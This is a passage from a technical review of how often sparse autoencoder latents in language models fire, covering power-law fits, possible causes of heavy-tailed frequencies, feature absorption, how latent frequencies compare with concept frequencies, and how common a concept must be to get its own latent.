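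2. Remove dead latents and any separate cluster of almost silent ones, and report how many there were. Where the cluster overlaps with the rest, Bricken and colleagues separate it by also using each latent's bias and the match between its encoder and decoder directions.
3. Divide the documents at random into two halves, and use one for ranks and the other for frequencies in any rank plot.
4. Fit a shifted power law, a truncated power law and a lognormal by maximum likelihood to all latents above the smallest count that the sample can measure reliably. A search for the best lower limit is useful as an extra, provided that the result includes the share of latents it leaves out.
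5. Check each fit against artificial data and compare the fits by likelihood ratio. Resampling whole documents would show how much bursts add to the uncertainty.
6. Report the ratio of observed to predicted frequency for the rarest quarter of latents, then repeat the count with ten times as many tokens, a longer training run and a wider SAE.

The last step is to test the explanations. A shortfall due to sampling should shrink with more tokens, and one due to undertraining should shrink with more training. If a gradual limit on the dictionary causes the shortfall, the latents of a wider SAE should follow the power law to lower frequencies before falling below it. If the features themselves have a steep tail, the bend should stay at about the same frequency in every SAE wide enough to reach it.

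No one appears to have published such a test on SAE latents. Peter and Søgaard used linear regression, Ayonrinde reported R² for only one type of curve, and Gao and colleagues described their histogram as approximately Gaussian without comparing it to a power law. The data would be easy to collect, since the SAEs from *Llama Scope* and from Gao and colleagues are public and the test needs only a count of how often each latent fires.

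## Why would firing frequencies be heavy-tailed?

A few latents fire thousands of times as often as most others, which needs explaining whether the curve is a power law or a lognormal. Latent frequencies may follow the uneven frequencies of concepts in text (inheritance). The dictionary may contain several kinds of latent, each with its own typical frequency (mixing). Random processes unrelated to meaning may produce the same curve (chance), or training may favour latents that already fire often. More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from a rank-frequency curve alone.

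### Inheritance

Ayonrinde compares latents to words. Words are the units of meaning in a sentence and features are the units of computation in a language model, so whatever makes word frequencies Zipfian may do the same for feature frequencies. Ayonrinde also notes that people find some concepts more prevalent than others, so latents that stand for human concepts should differ in frequency too. In the simplest version of this idea, a latent for Arabic script fires on roughly 0.13% of tokens because 0.13% of tokens are Arabic.

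Even if every latent detected its concept perfectly, latents and concepts could have different frequency curves. Suppose one concept occurs on 1% of tokens and another on 0.1%. If the SAE splits the common concept evenly among ten latents, all eleven latents fire on 0.1% of tokens. Michaud and colleagues model SAEs that give common features more latents, which would flatten the curve. Inheritance therefore predicts that each individual latent fires about as often as its concept occurs. It also predicts that an SAE trained on a different mix of text will have correspondingly different frequencies.

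If latents inherit their heavy-tailed firing frequencies from the concepts they represent, the cause can't be specific to language. Han and colleagues also found heavy tails in an image model's latents, using pictures of textures, birds, cars, food and flowers. Only 0.25% to 1.83% of the latents in use were active in more than half of the images. Visual concepts may also occur with uneven frequencies, but that would leave unexplained why so many sorts of concepts do.

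### Mixing

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) argue in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* that a hidden variable can produce Zipf's law by mixing groups of observations that don't follow the law themselves. (They call it a "latent variable", but it is unrelated to SAE latents.) Their argument applies to any list of observations whose probabilities add up to 1, such as words.

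1. Define the energy of an observation as E = −log P, where P is its probability. Common observations have low energy. Zipf's law, which makes rank proportional to 1/P, becomes log r = E + constant.
2. Let P(E) be the probability density of the energy of a random draw. Each observation with energy E has probability e^(−E), so there must be e^E P(E) distinct observations per unit of energy. Rank counts the observations at or below a given energy, which gives dr/dE = e^E P(E).
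3. Integrate and take logarithms. The result is log r(E) = E + log P_S(E), where P_S is an average of P over all energies up to E, with most weight on the nearest ones.
4. Compare this with the first step. Zipf's law holds exactly where P_S is constant, which means that a random draw is equally likely to be common, rare or anything between.
5. Let the energy depend on a hidden variable z. P(E) is then an average of the distributions for each value of z. If these are narrow but have well-spread centres, their average is broad.

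P_S doesn't have to be perfectly flat. Doubling it shifts log r by only 0.7, which is small when energies cover a wide range. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014), an earlier version of the work, illustrates the range with ordinary words. The word "and" has an energy of 3.8 and "Zipf's" has an energy of 15.7, so "and" is about 150,000 times as common. A broad bell curve can also come close to Zipf's law, which is consistent with how hard it is to tell the two apart in the middle of an SAE's ranking.

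For words, Aitchison and colleagues take the hidden variable to be the part of speech. English has few conjunctions, which are common, and many nouns, most of them rare. Neither group follows Zipf's law by itself, but all the parts of speech together do. Verbs may follow it by themselves, perhaps because "is" fits almost any context and "gather" fits few. Part of speech accounts for 58% of the variance in energy.

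A plausible hidden variable can still be the wrong one. Zebrafish antibody sequences also follow Zipf's law, and in 2014 Aitchison and colleagues predicted that sequences of any one length would not. When they tested this for their 2016 paper, they found the law at every length. Length explained less than half of the variance in 12 of the 14 data sets. They point to random growth and decay as an additional mechanism.

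The argument is stronger for observations with many parts. Aitchison and colleagues recorded 30 cells from mouse retinas and treated each pattern of firing and silent cells as one observation. A flash of light changes the firing rates of most cells together, so the time since the flash is a hidden variable. As that time changes, the typical energy of a pattern of n cells varies by an amount proportional to n. There are 2^n possible patterns, so the logarithm of rank also covers a range proportional to n. Because both ranges grow in proportion to n, deviations from Zipf's law become relatively smaller as n grows. If the cells varied independently, the spread of energies would grow only with the square root of n, which is too slow to produce the law. The law also fails if there are large gaps in the range of energies.

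This result concerns the frequencies of whole patterns. It may apply to SAEs, since activations are high-dimensional and text has many hidden variables, such as topic and language. It would then predict that combinations of active latents follow Zipf's law, but it implies nothing about the frequencies of single latents. In the simplest example from Aitchison and colleagues, every element is active equally often.

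The counting steps do carry over to single latents. Pick one firing at random from all the firings in a sample. It belongs to latent i with probability pᵢ/L0, and these probabilities add up to 1. Zipf's law then requires each band of log frequency to contribute the same number of firings. Four invented kinds of latent show how mixing could achieve this:

| Kind of latent | Number | Frequency of each | Contribution to L0 | Last rank × frequency |
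|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Common words | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Topics | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Names | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.11 |

The rank curve is flat within each kind, but across the whole dictionary it forms a staircase with an average slope close to −1. That slope depends on the numbers in the table. If each kind had only three times as many latents as the one before, s would be about 2.1. Mixing kinds readily explains the wide range of frequencies, but an exponent near 1 also requires the number of latents to grow from one kind to the next about as fast as their frequency falls.

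One could test whether mixing is the main cause of the heavy tail by sorting latents into kinds and calculating how much of the variance in log frequency the kinds explain. If it is, frequencies should span a much narrower range within each kind than across the whole dictionary. Mixing is compatible with inheritance, since kinds of latent may differ in frequency because the corresponding kinds of concept do.

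### Chance

Imagine someone pressing keys at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely. Every string between spaces counts as a word. Wentian Li pointed out in 1992 that such words also follow Zipf's law, and the reason is simple arithmetic:

| Word length | Possible words | Share of all words typed | Frequency of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 3.7% | 1 in 702 |
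| 2 | 676 | 3.6% | 1 in 18,954 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 3.4% | 1 in 511,758 |

In randomly typed text, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the frequency of each by 27, so the exponent is log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01. Aitchison and colleagues treat this as another case of mixing, with word length as the hidden variable, though the words have no meaning and no one chose them for a purpose.

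So the similarity between the curves for words and latents proves little. A rank-frequency curve also discards the identity of each item. Shuffling which latent stands for which concept would leave both curves unchanged, even though it would remove the link between each latent's frequency and its concept's frequency.

Random typing fails as an account of real language because it predicts that each part of speech is Zipfian by itself. The same test would work for latents. If frequency is unrelated to meaning, then latents for punctuation, scripts and people's names should all have the same spread of frequencies as the whole dictionary.

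The SAE itself also introduces chance, because random encoder directions differ in how well they line up with the activations. Suppose a latent's input is normally distributed over tokens, and the latent fires when the input is more than three standard deviations above zero. If the mean input is zero, the latent fires on 0.135% of tokens. If the mean is one standard deviation higher, it fires on 2.3%, and if the mean is one lower, on 0.003%. Modest differences in alignment could thus make frequencies differ 700-fold.

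Ayonrinde's measurements before training are consistent with this. The firing frequencies in an untrained SAE already follow a Zipf curve down to about rank 3,000, even though its latents haven't learned any concepts. But the SAE still receives activations that a language model computed from real text, so chance may not be the only influence on these frequencies.

### Training

A latent that fires less gets less training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes the extreme case, a latent that never fires. The gradient is zero wherever a standard encoder outputs zero, so this latent gets no training signal that could make it fire again.

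Ayonrinde attributes dying latents to a milder feedback loop and suggests that the same loop shapes the whole distribution of firing frequencies. The suggestion draws on an analogy with preferential attachment, in which things that are already common gain the most. Latents that happen to fire more at the start of training would then increase their lead over the rest.

If early luck matters this much, latents with the same meaning should have different frequencies in SAEs trained from different random starts. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on four vision and language models, using several random starts for each. They paired the latents from different runs by direction, and the activations of paired latents had an average correlation of only about 0.57. This leaves room for luck, but they did not compare firing frequencies. A more direct test would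 be to train an SAE on artificial features that all have the same frequency, because a heavy tail in its latents could not come from the data.

Other evidence suggests that rare latents still develop during training, only more slowly. In Ayonrinde's data, the point where frequencies drop below the Zipf curve moves much further down the ranking during training, so a large part of the dictionary comes to fit the curve. The feedback loop is therefore a better explanation for the remaining shortfall than for the curve itself. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, saw a similar delay in small networks trained on 512 artificial features with power-law frequencies. The number of neurons that responded to just one feature kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, because rare features take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss.

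The feedback is also limited by how often a concept occurs. A latent that detects only Arabic can't fire more often than Arabic occurs, however much training it gets, unless it starts to detect something else.

### Making SAEs use their latents more evenly

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs allow a direct experiment because they fix in advance how many tokens in a batch each latent fires on. One version gave every latent the same number of tokens, while the other set the numbers by the shifted Zipf curve. Both used activations from GPT-2 small.

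With these settings, the uniform version requires each latent to fire on about 12 of the 1,536 tokens in a batch, because about 0.8% of all token-latent pairs are active. A latent for something as rare as Arabic script (0.13% of tokens) would have about two suitable tokens in an average batch and would have to fire on ten others. A latent for something present in 40% of tokens would have to stay inactive on about 600 suitable tokens. With a Zipfian budget, roughly 3,000 of the 24,576 latents fire on more than 12 tokens per batch and the rest on fewer, down to one for the rarest.

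The Zipfian version scored more than 10% higher on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 100% means the replacement doesn't make predictions any worse. Uniform use of latents evidently fits the activations badly.

Chaudhry and colleagues got a related result when they changed the sparsity penalty. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 70M, a small open language model, and compared their method with TopK at an L0 of about 128. In the TopK SAEs, the top 10% of latents accounted for 86% of the total activation. The new method reduced this to 48% and cut the share of dead latents from 12% to 3%, but explained variance fell from 0.904 to 0.854. On Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance fell more, from 0.656 to 0.469.

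It isn't clear which part of the new method evened out the activity across latents. Chaudhry and colleagues credit a penalty that they describe as heavier for highly active latents, but their formula penalises the least active ones most. The method also penalises the square of each activation, which discourages concentrating activation in a few latents and may be the cause instead. The encoders also differ, so the comparison is less controlled than Ayonrinde's.

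Both results are evidence against the idea that latents fire at uneven rates merely because of a flaw in training. If that were the reason, SAEs with more even firing rates should reconstruct activations about as well. Ayonrinde's procedure may exaggerate the gap between the uniform and Zipfian versions, because it first trains an SAE without fixed budgets and then fine-tunes it with them. If the uniform version also began this way, it had to undo an uneven pattern that the Zipfian version could keep.

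Neither experiment shows that the frequency of concepts in text is the cause. A uniform budget would also do badly on artificial activations whose features had uneven frequencies chosen by a random number generator, with no text involved. Ayonrinde's result also doesn't favor Zipf's law over other uneven distributions, because the comparison was with a uniform budget, not a lognormal or other uneven one. Testing inheritance would require changing how often certain concepts occur in the text and checking whether the best budget for their latents changes to match.

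### Zipf's law as an assumption in artificial data

Researchers who test SAEs on artificial features now often give those features Zipfian frequencies. They often base this assumption on the same few sources, so the studies that share it are not independent evidence for it. *SynthSAEBench* cites Piantadosi's review of word frequencies, Ayonrinde's fit and a 2023 theory by Michaud and others about how language models improve with size. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier cited only Piantadosi's review, which is evidence about words rather than latents.

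The benchmarks also use different power-law exponents. The default is 0.5 in *SynthSAEBench* and 1.1 in the power-law experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, while *Position* (2025) includes a test with 2.0. Choi and colleagues try four values from 0 (all features equally common) to 1, and say it is unclear which best matches real activations. Their justification for uneven frequencies is more independent than those of the other benchmarks, because they cite a 2024 study by Udandarao and colleagues of how often concepts occur in web-scale training data. That study supports the claim that some concepts are more common than others, but it does not settle whether latents fire as often as the concepts occur.

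## Does a latent fire as often as its concept appears in text?

Indirect evidence suggests that a latent's firing frequency often differs from how often its concept appears in text. Some latents fire many times more often than you would expect from their labels, while others don't fire on most of the text that their labels describe. No one appears to have published a study that compares each latent's firing frequency with a corpus count of its concept across many latents.

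### Words and latents in the same collection

Clavié and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because their plot for MS MARCO also includes ordinary words and the terms that a search model called SPLADE-v3 assigns to documents. Words and latents both roughly follow Zipf's law, but the latents have a flatter slope and are saturated at the top. SPLADE-v3 has no counterpart to very common words such as "the". The most saturated latents do little to distinguish one document from another. Removing the 327 most active latents, or 1% of the dictionary, lowered search quality by only 1%, while removing 10% lowered it by 8%.

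The latents also differ from words in what they respond to. Clavié and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort all the latents into three categories, then checked 500 of the results by hand and agreed with every one. About a third of the latents respond to a word form, such as "bridge" in the names of various bridges. A tenth respond to a narrow meaning, such as buying, whether the text has "bought" or "purchase". The majority respond to broad topics, such as archaeology or software development. A topic doesn't correspond to any single word, so the two curves show the frequencies of different kinds of things. Grouping many rare words under one topic would also raise frequencies in the tail, which could partly explain the flatter slope.

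Even without this difference, comparing the two distributions can't show whether the latent for "bridge" fires as often as "bridge" occurs, because it doesn't match each latent with its concept.

### When the two frequencies agree

Two quantities determine how a latent's frequency compares with its concept's. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Let p be the firing frequency and q the concept frequency. The share of tokens on which the latent fires and the concept is present equals p × specificity. It also equals q × sensitivity. Therefore

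p / q = sensitivity / specificity.

Here are some invented cases for a concept that occurs on 1,000 of every million tokens:

| Case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Firings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Even split among ten latents | 10% | 100% | 100 for each latent |
| Other latents absorb a fifth of the mentions | 80% | 100% | 800 |
| Many unrelated firings | 90% | 10% | 9,000 |
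| Misses and unrelated firings cancel out | 30% | 30% | 1,000 |

The latent in the last row fires exactly as often as its concept occurs, but it misses 70% of mentions and 70% of its firings are on other text. Equal frequencies are necessary for a perfect match but not sufficient. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied has a specificity of 81%, so it would fire as often as Arabic occurs only if its sensitivity were also 81%.

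### Splitting and absorption

When a concept is split across several latents, each fires less often than the concept appears, but each may still match a narrower concept exactly. The mismatch comes from a label that is too broad. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Gemma Scope SAEs had a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Neither would fire as often as tokens start with the letter, uppercase or lowercase, but the two together might.

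Absorption is harder to correct for because it leaves gaps in a latent's firing that no one would expect from its label. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When the researchers made one of the rarer features active only when the common one was, the common feature's latent fired only when the rarer feature was absent, on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. The rarer feature's latent fired on the remaining 5%, and its output direction combined both features. The reconstruction was just as good, and the two latents together contributed 0.25 to L0 instead of 0.30, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

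The same thing happens in language models. An SAE on Gemma 2 has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of that word. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent's output that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. So the model uses the "starts with S" feature on "short", and counting the firings of the "starts with S" latent underestimates how often the model uses that feature.

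Absorption could remove a large share of a general latent's firings in running text, because common words are the most likely to have their own latents. If words starting with S made up 60,000 of every million tokens, and the ten most common made up 20,000 of these, absorbing those ten would cut the general latent's frequency by a third. In an online discussion of *A is for Absorption*, one of the researchers also describes partial absorption, which leaves the general latent's frequency unchanged because the latent still fires, but weakly.

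How often a latent fires also depends on the SAE's settings. For first letters, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while a high L0 gives the reverse. By the formula above, latents fire less often than their concepts occur when L0 is low and more often when it is high, even with the same text and language model.

It is unclear whether larger SAEs would fix the problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a broad latent lost to splitting should return once the SAE is large enough. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. As the SAEs grew, the best latent for words starting with "a" became worse at detecting them, then improved again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many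 latents per text as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused it. About 70% of latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had close counterparts in every larger one, and more common latents were more likely to have them. This suggests that common concepts could keep similar latents, and therefore similar frequencies, as SAEs grow. But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity is not enough to remove it.

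### How much text do latents miss?

Anthropic measured sensitivity, or how often a latent fires when its concept is present, for latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance to each from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or more and checked whether the latent fired anywhere in them. This test is lenient, because one firing in 128 tokens is enough to pass. Even so, the three latents with enough data failed to fire in most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue inhibits the growth of axons, which Claude had rated 10.

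Other latents fired on some of the text that the highlighted ones missed. One fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences latent was inactive. For each concept, another latent responded to more of the snippets than the highlighted one did, though it usually fitted the label less well. The latent with the broadest coverage of brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain. Anthropic presented this work as preliminary, and three latents are a small sample.

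Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) got better results in a much larger study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar texts, and measured sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated the latent. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Even among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one SAE, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so poorly written test texts don't seem to be the reason for the failures.

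The two studies' results probably differ because they compare latents with different things. Anthropic started from a human-chosen label, while Tian and colleagues started from texts on which the latent already fired and used no label. A latent that detects one narrow kind of neuroscience writing could score 0.9 on their test and very low on Anthropic's. So latents may cover the concepts they detect fairly well, but those concepts are often narrower than the labels imply. A comparison between firing frequency and concept counts therefore depends on the label as much as on the latent.

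Tian and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.06) between sensitivity and firing frequency. If that held for all latents, missed mentions would scatter latent frequencies around concept frequencies but would not make rare latents systematically too rare. However, the study left out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and its two filters together removed 79% of the latents sampled from the SAE where it measured this correlation. The result therefore provides little evidence about the rarest latents.

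### Firings that don't fit the label

A latent's frequency falls when it misses mentions of its concept and rises when it fires on unrelated text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a latent's label fitted the text where it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* used the results to criticise the label "Golden Gate Bridge". The label fits when the latent fires strongly, but at a typical firing the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The post estimates, by eye from a graph, that strong firings make up less than 10% of the total.

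Suppose a sample has 100 tokens about the bridge, and the latent fires on 90 of them and on 810 others, nine times as often as the concept occurs. Counting only strong firings would help, as it does for the Arabic latent, but it would also miss some real mentions. A stricter threshold might leave 65 firings, 60 of them correct. At some threshold in between, the latent would fire about 100 times, though not necessarily on the 100 tokens about the bridge. Adjusting the threshold can therefore often make the frequencies match, so a match means little unless the researchers fixed the threshold in advance.

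One reply to the post suggests weighting firings by their strength, because removing weak firings harms the language model's predictions less than removing strong ones. This would better measure how much a latent is about the bridge, but it would not measure firing frequency, which the power laws in earlier sections describe.

### Counting the concept

Even if a latent matched its concept perfectly, one would still have to count how often the concept occurs, and a text search can miscount it in several ways. For example, the same string may have several meanings. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found a latent that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. The SAE with 131,072 latents has separate latents for these. A search for "transform" would count all three meanings, so its count would be too high for any of the separate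 latents.

The search would also miss text that refers to a concept without naming it. The latent for the Transformers franchise fires on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, and the one for electrical transformers fires on "why crgo core is used?" (CRGO is a type of steel used in their cores). A concept may also have several names. Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in different languages, so counting only English names would underestimate how often those concepts appear.

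Deciding how many tokens one mention covers is also difficult. If a bridge is named once every 10,000 tokens and its name is three tokens long, its concept frequency is 1 in 10,000 by mentions and 3 in 10,000 by tokens. A latent that fires only on the last token of the name would match the lower figure, and one that fires on all three tokens would match the higher. For a topic such as neuroscience, one could count a few technical terms or every token in an article about it, and the results might differ a hundredfold.

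Anthropic had a language model rate the text, which avoids relying on exact strings. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with each other and with human spot checks. But the ratings form a scale, so the concept frequency depends on the chosen cutoff. Rare concepts also require rating a lot of text. The 160,000 snippets, which contain about 20 million tokens, included too few relevant passages to test the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Counts are most reliable for concepts that can be defined by characters or word forms, such as Arabic script, but many latents have no such definition.

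### Are rare latents stable enough to compare?

If a latent appears in only one training run, its frequency may reflect that run more than the text or the language model. *Position* gives figures on this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The study paired latents from independent runs and measured the similarity of their output directions, where 1 means that they are identical:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
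|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rare latents agree less on average, but their level of agreement varies widely. The standard deviation in the rarest group is 0.28, so some of its latents recur almost exactly.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same question with 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. About 52% of the latents were stable, with close matches in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A rate of 0.18%, or 1,800 tokens in a million, is still high by the standards of large SAEs, so instability is not confined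 to the rarest latents. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Many unstable latents also have no obvious concept to count. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. A latent can also have a sensible description without being reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few of the latents were stable, yet their descriptions could still score highly on automatic tests.

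As a group, unstable latents cover much the same part of activation space in every run, but each run divides it up differently, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional space. The latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, which may include feature manifolds, it would make more sense to compare the concept's frequency with how often any latent in the group fires.

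Firing frequency alone is a poor predictor of which latents will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this stability from a single run on Pythia-70M. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best single statistic, at 0.82, was how close a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Six statistics combined scored 0.87. Firing frequency scored 0.61, and on GPT-2 it did no better than guessing.

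This is compatible with the table above, because Lim and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million. Above that frequency, the average similarity in the table rises only slowly. Stable latents and their counterparts in other runs fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so their frequencies should be similar too, which is encouraging for comparisons with text. There is much less evidence for latents that fire a few times per million tokens, so a comparison with concept counts should use only those that recur in several runs.

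### What a pair-by-pair study would need

Some of the data for such a study already exist. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents, has firing frequencies for Gemma Scope, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used. The study would still need concept counts, preferably on the same tokens.

Latent and concept frequencies could be highly correlated even if most latents fired much more or less often than their concepts appear, because concepts vary so widely in frequency. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the concept frequencies have a standard deviation of 1, and latent frequencies are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5), regardless of how common the concept is. The correlation between the logarithms would still be 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 0.89. With typical errors of a factor of ten, it would be 0.71. The study should therefore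 report the ratio p/q for each pair, and whether this ratio changes as concepts get rarer.

The agreement could also come from how the pairs were chosen. Picking the latent with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, favors pairs with similar frequencies, because an F1 of 0.8 is possible only if p/q lies between 0.67 and 1.5. Chanin and colleagues used a method that doesn't require the latent to fire as often as the concept appears. They trained a simple classifier to detect each first letter from the language model's activations, then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the classifier's.

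## How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

Many concepts can't be compared with a latent because the SAE has no latent for them. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had its own latent in their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet depended closely on how common the concept was. Half of the concepts with a frequency slightly below 1/N had their own latent, where N is the number of live latents in the SAE. The pattern is clear, but it comes from a few hundred nouns and one language model, and no one appears to have published a replication.

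### The experiment

For each concept, Templeton and colleagues took three steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five latents with the strongest activations and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. A person judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent responds to.

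An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail because the latent is about a group of people. It would barely pass if "especially" replaced "such as". Most cases were much clearer.

Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked concepts that a single word can name with little ambiguity and that ranged widely in frequency. They measured frequency by searching for each name, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAEs' training text.

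Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts in every category, but even the largest had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, all of which Sonnet can name. Latents began to appear at roughly the same frequency in all four categories, even ones as different as cities and vegetables, which is some evidence that frequency matters more than subject.

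### The cut-off frequency

Let C(q) be the share of concepts with frequency q that have a dedicated latent. The cut-off frequency, q½, is the value of q at which C(q) is one half. With frequency on a logarithmic axis, the measured curves look like a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A standard formula for a curve of this shape is

C(q) = 1 / (1 + (q½ / q)^β)

where β sets how steep the rise is.

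The largest SAE has about 12 million live latents. One over 12 million is 8.3 in 100 million, or about 83 mentions per billion tokens, and the cut-off is slightly below that. The shares of dead latents give the corresponding values for the other two SAEs:

| SAE | Live latents | 1/N, in mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million latents | 2.7 million | 370 |
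| 34 million latents | 12 million | 83 |

The relationship holds only for live latents. Including dead latents would put the largest SAE's cut-off at 30 mentions per billion, well below the actual cut-off.

Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the curves by multiplying every concept frequency by N. On the new scale, a concept that occurs once per N tokens is at 1, whichever SAE is being tested. The three curves then nearly coincide. So C depends on q and N only through their product, and the cut-off is c/N, with about the same constant c for each SAE. An SAE with twelve times as many live latents should reach concepts that are twelve times rarer. (They suggest, as a speculation, that Zipf's law is behind this.)

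By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion live latents. If 65% of latents were still dead at that size, the SAE would need almost 3 billion latents in total. This is an extrapolation, although *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites it as something that Templeton and colleagues "found". Their SAEs cover a twelvefold range of live latents, and a billion is about 83 times the number in the largest.

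### How sharp is the cut-off?

The chance that a concept has its own latent rises gradually with how often the concept is mentioned, and the cut-off is the middle of that rise. The steeper the rise, the better the cut-off predicts whether a particular concept has a latent. The table shows this for the largest SAE, using two illustrative values of β, which sets the steepness, and a cut-off of 83 mentions per billion tokens for simplicity.

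| Mentions per billion tokens | Share with a latent, β = 1 | Share with a latent, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 9% | 1% |
| 28 | 25% | 10% |
| 83 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 75% | 90% |
| 830 | 91% | 99% |

With β = 1, a concept ten times as common as the cut-off still has a 9% chance of having no latent. Saying that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a billion latents therefore means that a billion latents give it an even chance of having its own.

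The real threshold is probably sharper than the measured one, because part of the slope may come from errors in the frequency counts. If the threshold were perfectly sharp but true frequencies typically differed from the counts by a factor of about three in either direction, concepts counted at a third of the threshold would still have a latent 16% of the time, and those counted at three times the threshold would have one only 84% of the time.

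Whether a concept gets its own latent may also depend partly on chance in training. Peng and colleagues retrained some of their SAEs from different random starts and paired the latents by direction. In the SAEs with 512 latents, 92% of latents had a close match in the other run, but in those with 32,768, only 54% did. If the same is true of SAEs trained on Sonnet, two training runs would cover somewhat different concepts near the cut-off, and a concept's frequency would determine only how likely it is to get a latent.

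The steepness also determines whether a gradual cut-off could produce the hump in the log histogram of firing frequencies. Suppose concepts follow Zipf's law and every dedicated latent fires exactly as often as its concept occurs. The histogram then levels off among the rarest latents without peaking if β = 1, but peaks exactly at the cut-off if β = 2.

### Counting the mentions

The search for names has known faults, such as counting the verb "lead" as the element. This kind of error makes a concept look more common than it is, so if the concept has no latent, it wrongly lowers the curve at high frequencies. Choosing words with few other meanings limits the problem.

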